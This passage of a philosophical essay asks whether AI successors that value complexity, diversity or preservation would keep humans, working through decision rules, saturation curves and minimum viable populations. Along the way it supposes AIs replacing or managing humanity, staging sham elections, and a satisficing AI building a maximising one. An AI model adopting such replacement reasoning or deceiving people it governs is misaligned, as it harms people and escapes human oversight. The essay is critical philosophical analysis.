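In his best-known example, one species has a 99 per cent chance of survival, another has a 1 per cent chance, and the same money could raise either chance by one percentage point. He would spend it on the species that is nearly safe. Suppose each species has unique genes worth 1, and the two also share genes worth 1. Making the first species certain to survive gains 0.01 from its unique genes and 0.0099 from the shared ones, which would otherwise be lost if both species died out. Helping the second also gains 0.01 from its unique genes, but only 0.0001 from the shared ones, because the first species will almost certainly preserve those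 anyway.

In a world run by AIs, humans would probably be the less secure species. Whatever humans shared with the AIs would be safe without them, so money spent on humans would protect little beyond what was uniquely human. Different assumptions could reverse this result, as Marginal Revolution notes, but it still shows that being endangered isn't enough to make a species a high priority if the aim is to preserve as much diversity as possible.

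### Bonuses, floors and bans

Two people can agree about how complex and diverse each outcome is and still disagree about which to choose. Suppose replacement has a complexity of 100 and a diversity of 12, while coexistence has a complexity of 99.9 and a diversity of 13. Keeping humans then lowers complexity by a tenth of a point and raises diversity by a point.

A *bonus* adds a fixed amount, w, to the score for each unit of diversity. Replacement then scores 100 + 12w and coexistence 99.9 + 13w, so humans stay if w is more than 0.1. A *floor* sets a minimum diversity, and the planner picks the most complex outcome that meets it. Both outcomes meet a floor of 12, so the planner chooses replacement, but only coexistence meets a floor of 13. A *satisficing* rule might accept any outcome with a complexity of at least 99 and a diversity of at least 12, which would permit either outcome. A *no-loss*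 rule forbids the planner from letting any existing kind die out, so humans stay.

Now suppose the planner could also replace humans with a thirteenth digital kind, for a complexity of 99.95 and a diversity of 13.

| Rule | Original two outcomes | With the extra option |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity alone | Replacement | Replacement, 12 kinds |
| Bonus above 0.1 | Coexistence | Replacement, 13 kinds |
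| Floor of 12 | Replacement | Replacement, 12 kinds |
| Floor of 13 | Coexistence | Replacement, 13 kinds |
| Satisficing (99 and 12) | Either | Any of the three |
| No existing kind lost | Coexistence | Coexistence |

The new option is as diverse as coexistence and slightly more complex, so no bonus, however large, can make coexistence win. Raising the floor doesn't help either, because any floor that excludes the new option also excludes coexistence. The bonus and the higher floor protected humans only because nothing else could supply the thirteenth unit of diversity with as little loss of complexity.

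Another weakness of a floor is that diversity above the minimum counts for nothing, so a planner with a floor of 12 would give up humans for even the smallest gain in complexity. Someone who set the floor at 13 to save humans would have to explain why 13 kinds are essential but a fourteenth has no value.

Earth's tiny share of the sunlight is a strong argument for keeping humans if a planner multiplies complexity by diversity, but it is nearly irrelevant if the planner adds a bonus for diversity. With the bonus, keeping humans would reduce complexity by 0.1 and add one kind, so w would have to be more than 0.1. This would still be true if the rest of the civilisation became a thousand times as complex, even though 0.1 would then be a much smaller proportion of the total. A planner who multiplied would compare proportions instead. Keeping humans would reduce complexity by about 4.5 parts in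 ten billion, if complexity is proportional to sunlight, while adding one kind to a population of twelve would raise diversity by about 8 per cent. On this rule, humans would be worth keeping until there were about 2.2 billion other kinds, as long as the same resources couldn't support a new kind instead.

### Is good enough safe enough?

Satisficing may appeal to people who value complexity but recoil from replacing humanity for a gain of 0.1. But it doesn't protect humans, because it also permits replacing them. And if successors face the choice repeatedly, choosing replacement once is enough to end humanity.

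The philosopher Ben Bradley raises a more basic objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). He examines several versions of satisficing as a theory of right action and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose humans use nothing that anyone else wants, and the world is on course for a complexity of 100 and a diversity of 13. A planner goes out of their way to wipe out humanity, which reduces diversity to 12 and benefits nobody. The result still meets the thresholds of 99 for complexity and 12 for diversity, so the rule permits it. Even a plain maximising rule with a small bonus for diversity would forbid it.

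In *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, Richard Yetter Chappell accepts this objection to a fixed standard for outcomes and proposes a limit on effort instead. People are obliged to make only so much effort, but within that limit they should do as much good as they can. The gratuitous extermination would then be wrong, because leaving humans alone would be better and would take no more effort. Humans might also have no duty to arrange their own extinction, since that is about as demanding as a duty can be. But AIs would have to replace humans if they could do it without much effort and replacement scored even slightly higher.

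Yudkowsky doubts that an AI built to settle for good enough would remain that way. It might meet its standard by building a second AI that maximises. If it had a 1 per cent chance of doing this in each century, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be 63 per cent. The designers could require every acceptable outcome to include living humans, but they would then be relying on a no-loss rule for humans.

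### What a ban on losses would commit successors to

A no-loss rule is the only one in the table that keeps humans after the planner finds a source of diversity that reduces complexity less. The rule applies however much complexity falls, so it would still require keeping humans if doing so reduced complexity by 50 points instead of 0.1.

Applied consistently, a duty to preserve existing kinds would also protect many things nobody is trying to save, such as mosquitoes and the parasites that live on people. Every new design of digital mind would have to be preserved permanently once someone built it. If keeping a design running took one millionth of the civilisation's resources, a million designs would use everything, and the successors could never build another. They might respond by making fewer kinds of mind, which would reduce variety. Storing a copy of each old design would take far fewer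 resources, but if an archive is enough for a digital mind, the defender of humanity has to explain why it isn't enough for humans.

A defender could limit the ban to kinds that matter in some other way too, or to kinds that already existed when the AIs took over. Diversity alone doesn't justify either limit, so the defender would need another reason, such as existing things having a special claim to be kept.

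Alexander gives a different reason to protect humans in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He expects that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and he doesn't think this would make Page a speciesist, because people have basic rights to life, liberty and property. These rights don't depend on how much complexity or diversity humans add, so the aliens couldn't justify the attack by showing that they would add more. But the rights only protect people from being killed or robbed, and don't require humanity to continue. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. Humanity could also die out without any violation of rights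 if people freely chose to have no more children.

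## How many humans would be kept, and what lives would they lead?

A reward for diversity can give a reason to keep humanity without giving a reason to keep anyone now alive, because it attaches to a kind of being or a type of experience, whereas rights to life and liberty belong to individual people. If a planner counts kinds, a village of humans scores the same single point as eight billion people. Leinster's measures don't depend on population size either. Under these rules, the score would also stay the same if everyone alive today died and machines raised a new generation from stored embryos.

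### How much would a few people supply?

On the Saturation View, more people add value, but each additional person adds less than the one before. With the toy curve φ(x) = x/(x + 1), a region reaches half its possible value at an intensity of 1, 90 per cent at 9 and 99 per cent at 99. Suppose eight billion people give the human region an intensity of 99. About 730 million people, living as well as before, would then give the region 90 per cent of its possible value, and about 80 million would give it half.

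A planner who wanted the highest possible score might still keep more people than that. In the ten-region example with 100 units of resources, the best plan gives humans about 25.5 units. But a planner who gave them much less, and spent the rest on digital minds, would lose very little:

| Resources for humans | Value of the human region | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | 0.96 | 9.85 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9.81 |
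| 1 | 0.50 | 9.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 8.92 |

Cutting the human population by nearly two-thirds lowers the score by 0.4 per cent. A planner willing to settle for 99 per cent of the best score could cut the population by about four-fifths.

These figures depend on treating human life as a single spot on the landscape. The more varied human experience is, the more people it takes to cover it. If human life covers a hundred separate spots, eight billion people spread evenly over them would give each spot an intensity of only 0.99 and would supply about half the possible value instead of 99 per cent. Eighty million people would supply about 1 per cent.

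The shape of the curve matters just as much. The table compares the toy curve with the example of soft saturation from MacAskill's draft for Forethought, φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which stays nearly straight for longer.

| Share of the region's value | Intensity needed, toy curve | Intensity needed, softer curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.25 |

If a population that supplies 99 per cent of its region's value shrinks to a ninety-ninth of its size, it still supplies half the value on the toy curve but only about 1.3 per cent on the softer curve.

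Soft saturation therefore seems to give people now alive a better claim to being kept, because halving humanity would halve what humans contribute. But a planner has no reason to keep humans until more efficient digital minds have largely filled their own regions. So a planner keeps humans if regions fill quickly, but has little reason to keep many. If regions fill slowly, the planner would want a great many humans if it kept any, but might keep none for a very long time.

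### The smallest population that would last

A planner who counts only kinds would want to know how few humans could keep the species going. Conservation biologists call this number the minimum viable population. The ecologist M. L. Shaffer defined it in 1981 as the smallest isolated population with a 99 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, allowing for chance, inbreeding and natural catastrophes. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) note in *Minimum viable populations* that he chose the percentage and the period "tentatively and arbitrarily". His standard may be too lax for successors who plan far ahead. If the risk stayed the same, a population that only just met it would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a million years.

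Geneticists approach the question through *effective* population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, explains the usual rule of thumb that an effective size of 50 limits inbreeding to about 1 per cent per generation, while 500 preserves enough inherited variation for the population to adapt to new conditions. Some biologists now double both numbers. Effective size averages only a tenth to a fifth of the actual number of animals, so *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014) converts an effective size of 500 into 2,500 to 5,000 animals.

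Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, reached a similar number with a different method. They collected published estimates for 212 species, adjusted each one to give the population a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, and found a median of 4,169 individuals. For humans, 40 generations is roughly 1,000 years.

The median is a poor guide to any particular species, though. Flather and colleagues found that, for species with several estimates in the same data, the figures ranged from 395 to 44,259 for grizzly bears and from 630 to 11,919 for mountain gorillas. Large numbers don't guarantee safety either, since passenger pigeons went extinct after once numbering three to five billion. *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary* (2011), a reply to Flather and colleagues, accepts that the minimum varies widely but calls it imprudent to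 ignore the concept for that reason.

Estimates for human space settlers depend even more on what the settlers have to achieve. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulated Mars colony that needed only 22 founders, but its population just had to stay at ten or more for 28 years, or quickly recover to that level after a drop. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculates that 110 people could do all the work needed to survive on Mars unaided, provided they keep time for sport, culture and entertainment to a minimum. AIs could do that work for a human population on Earth, so Salotti's limit might not apply there. They could also store eggs and sperm or edit genes, which would weaken the genetic limits.

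A very small population would probably have to live under close control. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a nearby star on a ship with room for 500. The program checks the population each year and, once the ship is 90 per cent full, bars conception until deaths make room. It pairs men and women at random, forbids children between relatives, and allows conception only between the ages of 32 and 40. Under these rules, every simulated voyage with 98 founders succeeded. With a fixed average of two children per woman and a narrower age range, even a population founded by 14,000 people died out after about 1,300 years. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they left out mutation and random genetic change.

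None of these numbers measures how much of human life a population preserves. Five thousand people are too few to provide one speaker for each of the world's 7,000 or so languages. If eight billion people give the human region an intensity of 99, 5,000 people would provide about 0.006 per cent of the value that eight billion do. So a minimum viable population is enough for a planner who counts kinds, but could be almost worthless to one who wants to fill the human region.

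Publishing a minimum population size also invites people to aim for it. Mark Schwartz made this objection in his review of *On the brink between extinction and persistence* by Pertoldi and colleagues, comparing the practice to mistakes in managing fisheries. AI successors with other uses for the land would also be tempted to keep only the minimum number of humans.

### Unusual people and common ones

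The Saturation View can also favour some humans over others. MacAskill contrasts "weirdos", whose lives are very unusual, with "normies", whose lives resemble many others. Suppose 99 clerks lead nearly identical lives with a welfare of 1 each, and a lighthouse keeper leads a unique life with a welfare of 3. If the view is applied to whole lives using the toy curve, one more unit of welfare for a clerk raises the score by about 0.0001, while one more for the keeper raises it by 0.05. Even a hundredth of a unit for the keeper raises the score about six times as much as a whole unit for a clerk, although the keeper is already better off.

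This is a major reason MacAskill prefers to count experiences. The keeper's breakfast may be as ordinary as anyone's, and a clerk may have an insight that nobody has had before. A planner who counts experiences no longer writes off a whole person as a duplicate. But the planner would still choose a new pleasure for the keeper over an equally good familiar one for a clerk, and someone whose pleasures were all common would keep losing such comparisons. Soft saturation removes most of this bias while numbers are small, because a common pleasure then counts almost as much as a rare one.

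### Separate cultures and engineered humans

A planner who wants varied experiences also has a reason to stop cultures from merging. Imagine five valleys with different ways of life, each with a total welfare of 3. Each valley scores 0.75 for its own type of experience, so together they score 3.75. If everyone moves to one city and lives alike, and total welfare rises from 15 to 25, the score falls to 0.96. The planner would therefore get a higher score by keeping people in their valleys, even if they would all be happier in the city. MacAskill's restricted version of Pareto doesn't forbid this, because it applies only when the types of experience stay the same.

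People who mix often invent new ways of life, so closing the roads might reduce variety in the long run. A defender could also use MacAskill's idea that only "variety worth having" counts, and deny that this includes a custom that survives because children can't leave. That judgement is reasonable, but it comes from a belief about how people should live, which the formula doesn't require.

Engineers could produce much larger differences by splitting humanity into several kinds. MacAskill's picture of a varied world includes people with "a vast range of physical forms". With 9 units of resources, ordinary humans could fill one region to 0.9. If nine engineered kinds had 1 unit each, and each had a separate region of the same size, they would fill each region to 0.5, for a total of 4.5. Even if ordinary humans were one of the nine kinds, they would have only a ninth of the resources.

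On Leinster's measures, the most diverse population might include no ordinary humans. Suppose engineers change 40 per cent of human traits to make people who can live in the deep sea, and a different 40 per cent to make people suited to low gravity. Each new kind has a similarity of 0.6 to ordinary humans, but the two have a similarity of only 0.2 to each other. This is the earlier case in which A and B left no room for humans. Each original human trait survives in at least one of the new kinds, so the most diverse population consists entirely of engineered humans. Someone who hoped diversity would protect humanity might accept that these people are still human, but none of them would be the kind of human they hoped to protect.

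### Would they govern themselves?

Counting kinds gives no reason to let humans govern themselves, because humans governed by AIs would still be human. The Saturation View gives a reason only if self-governing people have good experiences that managed people lack, which may well be true. People who govern themselves argue, take responsibility for their mistakes and sometimes change their society. But AIs could stage elections and let people believe that their votes counted. If types of experience differ only in how they feel, this could produce the same types as real self-government. A version of the view that counts achievements could distinguish the two, because voters in a staged election achieve nothing.

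Even then, the view might protect self-government for only some people. Suppose real self-government has its own region, and each of ten communities would add an intensity of 1 to that region if the community were free. The first free community adds 0.5 to the score, the second adds 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01. If freeing a community also lowers its contribution to other regions by 0.02, because free people sometimes choose badly, the best plan frees six communities and manages the other four.

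Free people might also choose to become more alike, redesign themselves or stop having children, and each choice would give a planner committed to variety a reason to overrule them. The Cosmos Institute's argument for experiments in living supports leaving them free, because they may discover good experiences that no planner could have predicted. This is probably the best argument for self-government that someone who values varied experience can make. It is weaker if the AIs can explore possible lives faster than humans can, and it would justify leaving people free only as long as they kept finding something new.

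Someone who believes people have a right to liberty would free all ten communities, even if the tenth added nothing to the world's variety.

### Does a welfare condition rule out miserable reserves?

A defender can answer that a reserve full of miserable people would lower the score on the Saturation View. Someone who counts kinds could similarly give a point for a kind only if its members have good lives.

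This would rule out the worst reserves, where people only suffer. It is less effective when the view adds up experiences and lets suffering saturate too. Suppose a person has ten joys of different types and ten pains of a single type, each with a strength of 1, and nobody else has had similar experiences. For that person, the joys and pains cancel out. But on the toy curve, each joy adds 0.5 and the pains together subtract only 0.91, so the life raises the score by 4.09. With twenty pains, the life is clearly bad for the person but still adds 4.05.

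If suffering counted in full, the life with ten pains would lower the score by 5, and the planner wouldn't create it. Another solution is to require every whole life to be good for the person who lives it. MacAskill prefers to count experiences, which doesn't impose that requirement. He accepts that, as a result, a large enough world of what Parfit called "rollercoaster" lives, whose great joys only just outweigh their great suffering, could be better than a world of excellent lives, and he doesn't find this repugnant.

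Even a condition on whole lives would allow a comfortable reserve where people were healthy and content but had no say in how they lived. The planner would also have little reason to improve the reserve. If the human region already has an intensity of 99, doubling everyone's welfare without changing the types of experience would raise the region's value only from 0.990 to 0.995.

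## Does it matter that humans already exist?

A planner who wants a varied world has to decide whether to measure variety over all of history or at each moment. Suppose ten digital designs share the world with humans for a thousand years, and then humans die out. If the planner counts every kind that has ever lived, the score stays at 11 after the extinction. If the planner counts only the kinds alive at each moment, the score falls from 11 to 10 and stays there.

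Someone who defends humanity by appealing to diversity therefore can't simply argue that extinction would make the world less varied. Extinction wouldn't reduce the variety of history as a whole, because humans have already added whatever variety they bring.

### Counting the dead

Counting kinds over all of history also rewards turnover. Suppose a world lasts ten centuries and has room for ten kinds at a time. If the same ten kinds live throughout, the total is 10, but if ten new kinds replace the old ones every century, it is 100. A planner who counted this way would want something new to replace humans. Adding up a separate count for each century gives 100 in both cases, so the planner would have no reason to favor turnover, but also no reason to resist it as long as a new kind replaces each one that is lost.

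The same choice arises for the Saturation View. In the original ten-region example, with a budget of 9 units, an intensity of 3 from past lives was enough for the best plan to spend nothing on new humans. Suppose past lives have instead given the human region an intensity of 9, or nine-tenths of its possible value. The best plan again spends everything on digital minds. It scores 9.08, of which 0.9 comes from past lives. The old plan, which spends about 20 per cent of the budget on humans, would score 8.91.

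New humans get a share only if the budget is above about 27.6 units, compared with 1.95 when past lives don't count. At that budget, each digital region has an intensity of about 30.6, and further spending on digital regions raises the score at the same rate as the first spending on new humans, 0.01. A planner with 100 units would give humans about 19 per cent, but this would raise the score only from 9.82 to 9.87. When past lives don't count, adding humans raises it from 8.92 to 9.85.

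The past lives of digital minds would count too. A civilisation with 9 units to use each century would pass 27.6 early in its fourth century, and would then have a reason to want humans again. Humans might be gone by then, unless someone had kept a few people or some embryos.

A defender of humanity can avoid this by measuring variety separately at each time. But then a civilisation could repeat the same varied century a million times and score a million times as much. Someone who objects to a million copies of one mind across space would need to explain why copies across time are any better.

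### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

A related complaint, the Egyptology objection, is that it seems strange for a choice between two future populations to depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived. The choice can depend on this under the Saturation View, but not under total utilitarianism, where the Egyptians add the same amount to both totals.

In his draft for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that the value of creating new beings depends partly on past lives, such as those of the ancient Egyptians, because whether a life adds variety depends on which other lives there are. But he thinks the dependence is mild, because if each life covers only a tiny area of the range of possible lives, the Egyptians and the beings we might create will seldom cover the same area. He says the same about aliens. Where the areas do overlap, he finds it natural that the past should matter.

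This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it helps the case for future humans less than the case for any other beings that people or AIs might create, because future humans would be the most like those who have already lived.

The problem is more extreme if the universe is infinite and distant lives already fill every region of the landscape. MacAskill concedes that it is hard to see how we could then fill any part that no other civilisation has filled. He falls back on infinitely small gains, but these don't always help, because which of two such gains is larger can depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice. In such cases the view may not determine whether to spend resources on humans or on digital minds.

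A defender could count only the lives that our choices can still affect, which would exclude both the Egyptians and the distant aliens. But MacAskill replied to Thornley that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, and a score that ignores most of the world doesn't measure that pattern. The restriction makes more sense for someone who cares what happens to the humans who are here now. Several philosophers have tried to justify that concern, which is different from valuing variety.

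### Valuing the thing, not just its value

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. His two main reasons are that we can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it, and that we can value something because of its special relation to us. He adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given, and not try to shape everything. The bias isn't absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes, so a large enough improvement could still justify a loss.

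Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He thinks this person has treated the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Similarly, a planner who replaced humanity to gain a little complexity would treat people as containers for it. Vidal and Delahaye's imperative to preserve organised complexity doesn't rule this out, because it protects a structure for the sake of the complexity it contains.

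Call any rule of this sort a *preservation clause*: it gives existing things a claim to be kept that possible replacements lack.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we shouldn't care about things merely for their value, but doubts that this is enough to justify a bias toward keeping the valuable things that already exist. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and lose it in acquiring another of her dresses, which you value in the same way. You valued the first dress for its own sake, yet it isn't obvious that you have much to regret. Similarly, we can value a sandcastle for its own sake without having a reason to make it last forever.

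Nebel's most important counterexample is pleasure. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody has a reason to prolong it when a slightly better one could replace it. On the Saturation View, experiences are what count by default, so Cohen's bias would have little to apply to. Nebel suggests, however, that people might reasonably want to preserve *types* of pleasure. If humans lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but gained more intellectual pleasure, the loss would still be regrettable. But a conscious emulation could preserve the type, so the clause protects humans only if it applies to people or to humanity as a whole.

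Nebel's own version gives us reason to preserve anything worth caring about for its own sake when continuing to exist would be good *for it*. This strongly protects every living person, because a person's life usually goes better if it continues. It offers much less to people who haven't been born. Nebel relies on the common view that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing. On that view, a generation that chose to have no children would deprive no possible child of anything.

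Humanity could still have a claim if things can be good or bad for the species itself, apart from its members. Nebel is inclined to think this is true of ecosystems and friendships. It seems plausible for a friendship, which a broken promise damages and a quarrel can end. It is harder to say what is good for a species, and especially whether being a small, well-managed population would be bad for it.

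### What would have to survive?

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. The first is to maximise the number of happy lives. The second is that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), and sustaining it is the right response to that value. Only the second is a reason not to replace humans with digital minds that could live more happy lives, provided those minds don't count as a continuation of humanity.

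Whether they count depends on what "humanity" means. Frick imagines a succession of human generations, each starting from scratch, unaware that the previous one existed. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity is lost. *'Humanity'* takes this to show that he means more than the existence of human beings. This broader meaning would explain what is wrong with letting everyone die and raising a new generation from stored embryos, even though the number of kinds would stay the same.

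But a successionist can use the same thought. If humanity is valuable because of its continuity of memory and culture, digital minds that remembered human history and carried on its arguments might preserve more of that continuity than embryos raised by machines would. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, so the deaths alone can't explain everything that seems terrible about extinction. The main difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will survive those who die. A successionist would say that those survivors could be AIs. To rule this out, Frick's defender needs to say that humanity includes living humans, not just the culture they began.

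### Where something came from

Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) offers a different reason why a replacement might fall short. Elliot considers mining companies that promise to restore dunes after mining them. He argues that even if nobody could tell the restored dunes from the originals, they would lack something of value, as a perfect forgery of a painting does, because people value a wild place partly for how it came to be there.

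Applied to humans, Elliot's argument is a reply to a planner who would let humanity die out because later AIs could rebuild it from genomes and scans. The rebuilt people might be just as happy and varied, but they would be to us roughly what the restored dunes are to the originals. They would still be people, and it would be wrong to treat them as forgeries. The argument could apply even in a world with no humans left to object, since it doesn't require anyone to be attached to the original. But it depends on giving weight to natural origins, which Shiller calls ad hoc when the purpose is to save humans.

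The argument over plastic forests is also partly about origins. The salesman offers more of every feature the visitor lists, and he would have a point if only those features mattered. The commenter who designed the superforest replies that real forests aren't as original as they look. By his figures, loggers have cut 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, and less than 1 per cent of the original forest in the East remains. He asks why someone who regrets that sudden change should oppose another that would bring the old forests back.

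Taken literally, Cohen's bias towards existing things wrongly favours the thin forest that is there now over the rich one that used to be. Nebel raises the same problem by arguing that if we had only a forgery of Aristotle's lost second book of the *Poetics*, and could get the original by destroying the forgery, we should. So a sensible preservation clause has to allow some restoration. It may have to allow some improvement too, since few people would refuse to replace a failing plantation with a healthy wood.

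These concessions help a successionist less than they might seem to. When people replace a poor forest with a better one, there are still forests. The human parallel is one generation following another, perhaps with fewer inherited diseases. Replacing people with machines is more like clearing every forest for something that isn't a forest. AIs also wouldn't be restoring an earlier, better population. And unlike trees, most people would object to being replaced.

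### Partiality to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, who told the story of the chimps and the llamas, objects to replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't choose to kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask her to do something similar on a larger scale. She doesn't claim that humans are better than their possible successors, and she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans.

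One reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. If biology can give us preferences we shouldn't act on, a preference for humans might be one of them. A defender of that preference can answer that most of us still endorse love of family after thinking about it, unlike cruelty. But a preference we endorse can still conflict with others we endorse. The same reader wants joy and varied minds as well as humans, and a world that excluded conscious AIs would have less joy and less variety.

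Two philosophers give attachment a larger role than Panickssery needs. In the 2015 Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Samuel Scheffler traced our reasons for caring about future generations to our disposition to sustain what we already value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that we become attached to things in our lives and that breaking an attachment is painful. This gives us a reason to favour something someone is attached to over something nobody is attached to yet. The same reason would apply to an old AI system that people had come to love.

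These are good reasons for humans deciding now whether to build their successors, but they have less force once the AIs are deciding. An AI without attachments to humans wouldn't have these reasons, although it might care about the pain that extinction would cause. If the last humans died content, no one would be left to feel that pain. An AI could also be partial to AIs. Panickssery doesn't think other people ought to prefer her family to theirs, so it would be hard for her to insist that other kinds of mind ought to prefer humans to their own kind.

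### Can a successionist accept such a clause?

A successionist who thinks it arbitrary to favour a species couldn't adopt Panickssery's preference as part of a theory of value. Cohen's bias is easier to accept, because it isn't specific to humans. Suppose a planner could replace the humans on one planet with robots worth 5 per cent more, and the robots on another planet, where conditions happen to suit humans, with humans worth 5 per cent more. A rule that a replacement must be at least 10 per cent better would protect the inhabitants of both planets. Someone who wanted to keep the humans but replace the robots would be relying on a preference for humans, even if they claimed to be favouring existing things.

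The clause therefore treats all species alike but distinguishes beings who already exist from those who could exist. Two planners following it would choose differently between the same two populations if each planner started with a different one. A theory of value that ranks outcomes by their complexity and variety doesn't consider which population was there first, so the successionist would have to add the clause as a rule about how to act.

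Alternatively, they could count history as part of what an outcome contains. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass argues that consequentialists can explain many cases like Cohen's by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The old statue may then be worth more than the new one without any special bias. But digital minds would have a history too, and the first conscious machine would have enormous historical significance. Sass allows that we may have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote them. That seems right, since nobody would start a war to create more battlefields to preserve. But accepting it brings back a bias towards what exists.

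Some critics think the bias is a mistake. *Against Conservatism About Value* points out that people are known to favour whatever they already have, so we would expect to find Cohen's view appealing even if it were false. The essay also distinguishes *one-shot* conservatism, on which replacing something is bad only at the moment of replacement, from *long-term* conservatism, on which it is bad for as long as the original would have lasted.

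The two versions could lead to opposite conclusions about whether to replace humanity. Suppose replacing humans would add 1 point of value per century. If losing humanity counts as a single loss of 100 points, the successors make up for it after 100 centuries, so the penalty would be negligible for a civilisation that expected to last millions of years. If the loss instead counts as 5 points for every century that humanity would have lasted, replacement falls further behind for as long as humans would have survived. The total penalty then depends on a forecast of how long that would have been. If humans would have died out after ten centuries anyway, the penalty is only 50 points, and the successors make up for it after fifty centuries.

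### Mosquitoes and old machines

Cohen's bias is less demanding than the no-loss rule, because it covers only valuable things and can be outweighed, but it would still give most species some protection. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes a narrower view, on which only one sort of value calls for conservation, and certain features of a thing directly warrant keeping it. That would avoid a general bias towards the status quo. But a defender of humanity could then no longer appeal to the mere fact that humans exist, and would have to show that humans have features that warrant conservation and that mosquitoes and obsolete programs don't.

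When there isn't room for both old and new digital minds, a clause requiring a replacement to be 10 per cent better would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose each new version is 1 per cent better than the last. The successors would keep the old version until the tenth new one, which is 10.5 per cent better.

But a clause that weak wouldn't save humans from much more capable machines. In the earlier examples, humans had a depth of 2 and digital minds a depth of 10. To keep humans, the clause would have to rule out any replacement up to five times as good. If the same clause applied to digital minds, they would need 162 successive improvements of 1 per cent before they could replace a single old design. Any general clause strong enough to protect humans from AIs that far exceed them would also protect early AIs from almost everything that came later.

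Successionists who wanted to avoid this could limit the strong clause to kinds that existed before a certain date, but companies might then hurry to build conscious machines before that date. Successionists could instead protect humans because humans made the first AIs, or because people alive today want their descendants to continue. These reasons are understandable but have little to do with complexity.

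### Diversity or preservation?

We can tell which value protects humans by removing one at a time. If a new digital kind offers as much complexity and variety as humans do, diversity gives no reason against replacing humans with it, as with the thirteenth kind in the earlier example. A preservation clause still protects humans in this case.

If the successors were so humanlike that biological humans added no variety, diversity would give no reason to keep humans, but Cohen's bias still would. Similarly, the existence of one twin gives nobody a reason to dispose of the other.

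Suppose humans had never existed, and a digital civilisation were deciding whether to create them. Valuing diversity might give it a reason to do so, if no other kind of mind could fill the human region. A preservation clause would not apply, because there would be no humans to preserve.

Diversity is therefore a reason to have *some* beings like us, whether or not any exist yet, but only until something else supplies the same variety. It can also help explain why humanity is worth preserving, since people value humanity partly for being unlike everything else. But when a planner could replace humanity with something at least as varied, the reason to keep humans comes from the preservation clause, which would give the same reason to a successionist who cared nothing for variety.
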